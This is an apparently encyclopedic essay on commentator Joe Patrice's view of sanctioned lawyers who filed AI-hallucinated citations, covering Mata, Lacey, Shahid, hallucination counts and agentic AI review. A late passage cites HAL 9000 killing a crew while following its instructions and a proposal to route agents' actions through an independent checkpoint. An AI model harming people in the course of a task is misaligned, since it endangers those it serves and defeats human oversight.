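Patrice and Williams (2023) discussed the case again on the podcast that June, in *Free Speech Hypocrisy, Hot Bench Troubles, And ChatGPT Legal Research*. Patrice said a brief might cite 10 or 15 cases, which a lawyer can just read. Some people had told him they suspected deliberate fraud, but he doubted it because any lawyer would expect the other side to look the cases up.

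Castel's order mostly supports Patrice's argument. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited, and Castel held that he acted in bad faith by signing the filing without any inquiry.

Schwartz had looked for the most important case, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but he didn't tell the court this when it asked for a copy. Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect and then gave misleading accounts of his research. Sloppy research alone, Castel wrote, would have been merely unreasonable. LoDuca had also asked for more time by falsely claiming he was going on vacation. Castel said the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean early. Patrice was right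 about who was at fault, but the court punished the lawyers largely for what they did after the warnings, which laziness doesn't fully explain.

His comparison with a database search also has a problem, because an unread Westlaw result may be irrelevant but is still a real decision. If a lawyer cites a fake decision, the other side has to search for a case that doesn't exist, and a judge who trusts the brief may rely on law that no court made.

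### Does convincing output make lawyers careless?

The main objection to Patrice's argument is that responsibility for an error is a separate question from what makes the error more common. A lawyer can be fully to blame for not checking a tool's answers even though their fluency and confidence make checking less likely. Patrice recognized this confidence in the same 2023 article, where he endorsed the nickname "Mansplaining as a Service" for generative AI, but he still wrote that adding it to a lawyer's research tools changed nothing about the duty to check. He was right about the duty, but his point doesn't address how often lawyers will perform it.

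*Mata* is mixed evidence for the objection. Schwartz said the fake cases seemed authentic because they had judges' names, detailed facts and legal analysis. But Castel called the analysis in *Varghese*, one of the fake cases, "gibberish". It begins with a wrongful death claim and then switches to a man whom an airline wouldn't let board an overbooked flight. A careful reader of the opening passages would have noticed the switch, so the text could fool only someone who was already skimming.

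Better tools may make skimming more tempting. In 2023, Patrice told listeners not to use a "novelty chatbot" for briefs. He said they could trust products built for lawyers on the same technology, but should still read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. Those rates are too high to justify the trust Patrice recommended, though they fit his advice to read the cases. They also give the objection some support, since a lawyer who gets several good answers for every bad one will probably start to relax. But the figures don't measure how lawyers behave, and newer versions of the tools may do better.

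### Sanctions as a warning to everyone else

Two years after *Mata*, larger firms were making the same mistake. Patrice's May 2025 Above the Law article, *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real $31K Sanction!*, covers *Lacey v. State Farm*. Ellis George and K&L Gates, one of the 50 largest US firms by revenue, had filed a brief with 27 citations. Michael Wilner, a former magistrate judge serving as special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), found that nine were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were fake.

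Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the decisions. He found this frightening because he had almost put the fake material in an order. This is stronger evidence than *Mata* that fake law can convince a careful reader. It also supports Patrice's argument, because the problem became obvious once Wilner looked up the decisions, which the two firms hadn't done. Patrice hoped that "almost" was an exaggeration and that Wilner would always have checked before ruling.

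Patrice again put the error "between the keyboard and the chair". He wrote that blaming AI for hallucinating was like blaming a vending machine for not serving a steak dinner. The sanction of about $31,000 covered part of Wilner's fees and $5,000 of the other side's costs. Wilner thought making the firms pay the full costs wasn't necessary for deterrence. Patrice suspected it was, because the lawyers in 2023 had the excuses of new technology and a small firm, and neither applied here.

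Patrice thought public humiliation had probably already taught these two firms their lesson. He saw the sanction as a warning to other lawyers, meant to "put the fear back into practitioners" who were handing their professional duties to AI. The law allows sanctions to serve that purpose, and Castel had also set his penalty partly to deter others. But a fine mainly deters people who know they are taking a risk. A lawyer who is sure the citations are real won't worry about a fine unless he learns from stories like this one that he might be wrong.

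### The fake case that a judge believed

In July 2025 Patrice reported on *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce in which the trial judge had relied on fake cases. The wife had asked the trial court to undo the divorce judgment because she hadn't received proper notice of the lawsuit. The husband's brief cited two cases that didn't exist, and the judge ruled for him in an order based partly on them. On appeal, the husband's side defended the order with 11 more citations that were fake or irrelevant, and cited one of the fake cases to support a request for attorney's fees. The appeals court said the errors suggested generative AI but didn't establish that anyone had used it.

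Patrice explained on that month's podcast, *The Hallucinations Are Winning* (Patrice, Rubino and Williams, 2025), that this can happen because a lawyer who files a motion often attaches a proposed order, and in a simple case a busy judge may just sign it. The order in *Shahid* seems to have come from the husband's lawyer.

In Above the Law's *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*, Patrice still blamed the lawyers. "It seems no amount of public embarrassment can overcome laziness," he wrote. But he admitted that he and many others had expected the embarrassment of *Mata* to end the problem. He had also taken some comfort in how opposing lawyers and judges kept catching the fakes. *Shahid* showed that a judge might miss them, and Patrice ended the article with "We're screwed."

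This was a bit too gloomy about *Shahid* itself, since the wife's lawyer found the fakes and the appeals court stopped the order. Patrice worried mainly about people who have no lawyer. He told his co-hosts that a tenant might lose an eviction case to an invented precedent without anyone finding out. Rubino expected judges' clerks to start printing every case cited, or software companies to sell a button that checks whether cases exist. Patrice replied that a judge with a routine divorce wouldn't bother, and that AI was making all the research products more expensive. He feared an "arms race" in which only richer litigants could afford the reliable tools. This complicates his advice about *Mata*, where the firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account and Schwartz said he had turned to ChatGPT as a last resort.

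### How common are fake citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches lawyers about data and AI in Paris, keeps the best count of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated material. His database also includes a few cases in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, so it can't measure the danger that worried Patrice most after *Shahid*.

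The software developer Willison (2025) reported 116 cases on 25 May 2025, 20 of them from that month. Like Patrice, he had wrongly assumed that the publicity around *Mata* would keep lawyers from repeating the error. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, a 20-fold increase in 18 months. The database was only about a month old at the first count, so part of the growth is probably Charlotin catching up on older cases.

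The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter had 117 cases so far, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions, but he thinks it is real and attributes it mostly to better AI models. He also told Robert that there weren't that many cases, all things considered, a much calmer view than Patrice's.

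If Charlotin is right about the cause, the decline counts against the claim that hallucinated citations aren't a technology problem. Lawyers could be as lazy as before and still cite fewer fake cases because their tools produce fewer. The decline doesn't affect Patrice's point about responsibility. Fear of sanctions may also have helped, but the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

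### Blaming the game

In Above the Law's *Has AI Managed To Make Lawyers Even Dumber?* (October 2025), Patrice reconsidered his argument. He recalled that the site had defended the technology after *Mata*, and wondered if it was time to "start hating the game" as well as the player. He wrote that fake citations kept coming whether the sanctions were mild or harsh, which undercuts the case for deterrence he had made in May.

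Patrice borrowed his explanation from Paul Virilio, a French philosopher who argued that speeding something up changes what it is. A lawyer who writes a brief slowly is also thinking the argument through. If AI produces the draft in minutes, checking the citations feels like a tedious interruption, and the lawyer is tempted to do it badly or give it to another bot. Patrice asked whether AI had exposed lawyers who were already careless or had caused more carelessness. He didn't choose between the two explanations, but in 2023 he hadn't treated the second as a possibility.

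He became more definite about agentic AI, which works through a task without a prompt at every step. In mid-2025 he had doubted that lawyers would want it. Above the Law's *‘Agentic’ AI Is The Hot Buzzword* points out that firms don't let a third-year associate from Harvard make decisions alone, so it was unclear why they would let an algorithm do so. That August, he wrote on Above the Law that "agentic" was an empty buzzword, and that the legal products using it were mostly ordinary automation with prompts written by professionals. He meant to reassure lawyers, because he worried the hype would scare them away from useful tools.

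A year later, in Above the Law's *Agentic AI And The QWERTY Problem*, he admitted he had been wrong to expect the label to fail with lawyers. He now thought most lawyers would rather not write prompts and were used to trusting providers to build things for them. He also saw a financial motive, since AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text. He cited research firm Gartner's estimate that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens as a single query.

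Patrice's main worry in the article is about the human who is supposed to check the result. Vendors promise a "human in the loop", but he wrote that it matters where in the loop the human is. A lawyer who used to look at a document at each stage of a four-day project now sees it once, when it looks finished, and he argued that this "blunts the review". He added that nobody wants to admit this. He cited no study, but his observation about how people read is plausible, coming from someone who edits for a living.

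His point about accumulating errors is easier to check. If each step is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a ten-step task has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of finishing without an error. Patrice cited research finding that models do worse after making mistakes, which would lower the figure, but catching some of the errors would raise it. He acknowledged that the researchers expected larger models to overcome the problem.

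Patrice still wanted lawyers to use AI and thought refusing would be a disservice to clients. He proposed slowing the process down so that people could edit and correct the work along the way, which would use up some of the time AI saves. In 2023 he had predicted that five or six hours of billable research would shrink to one. He now expected clients to ask why the work was taking so long and firms to resist paying for more reviewers, and he didn't say how lawyers would persuade them.

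### Who will be able to check?

Patrice's solution also depends on lawyers who are good enough to spot the mistakes. In a March 2026 article for Above the Law, reposted by Xira as *AI Won’t Replace Lawyers But Can Create Critical Shortage Of Good Ones* (2026), he returned to the worry about training that he raised over ROSS in 2016. He remained "deeply skeptical" that AI would replace lawyers, but he argued that firms that need fewer juniors would hire fewer, and that the juniors they did hire might learn less.

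His example was a second-hand story about a top litigator who suspected that associates were giving her corrections straight back to the AI. Patrice thought associates learned judgment by revising a memo ten times and seeing which problems the partner noticed first and which she left for later. If the associate only passes on the corrections, the partner might as well give them to the AI herself. He asked who would supervise this work in 10 or 20 years. The article has no hiring figures and relies on conversations at a conference, so it explains how a shortage could happen but offers little evidence that one has begun.

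### The favourable coverage, and the wider risks

Patrice's coverage of AI is often favourable, even when the user is a judge. In 2024 Patrice wrote about an appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who had used ChatGPT to develop his reasoning, under a headline that said it made "more sense than you'd think". Newsom had asked it for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. This is much safer than asking for precedents, because a judge can compare the answer with dictionaries and his own sense of the word. In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (2026), Patrice made fun of an AI mistake, but mainly of how hard the courts make it to ask for a lawyer.

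In these articles, he mostly jokes about the wider risks of AI, with references to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. In a more serious aside from mid-2025, Patrice pointed out that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew because it is following its instructions, and wrote that "trying to do the job correctly was the problem." He used this only to argue for human oversight of legal software. By August 2026 he considered the security of AI agents a "solvable problem". His example was a week-old working paper by Eric Swidey, which proposed giving agents no passwords or other credentials and sending every important action through an independent checkpoint. One proposal is weak support for that much confidence, and Patrice didn't report any test of it.
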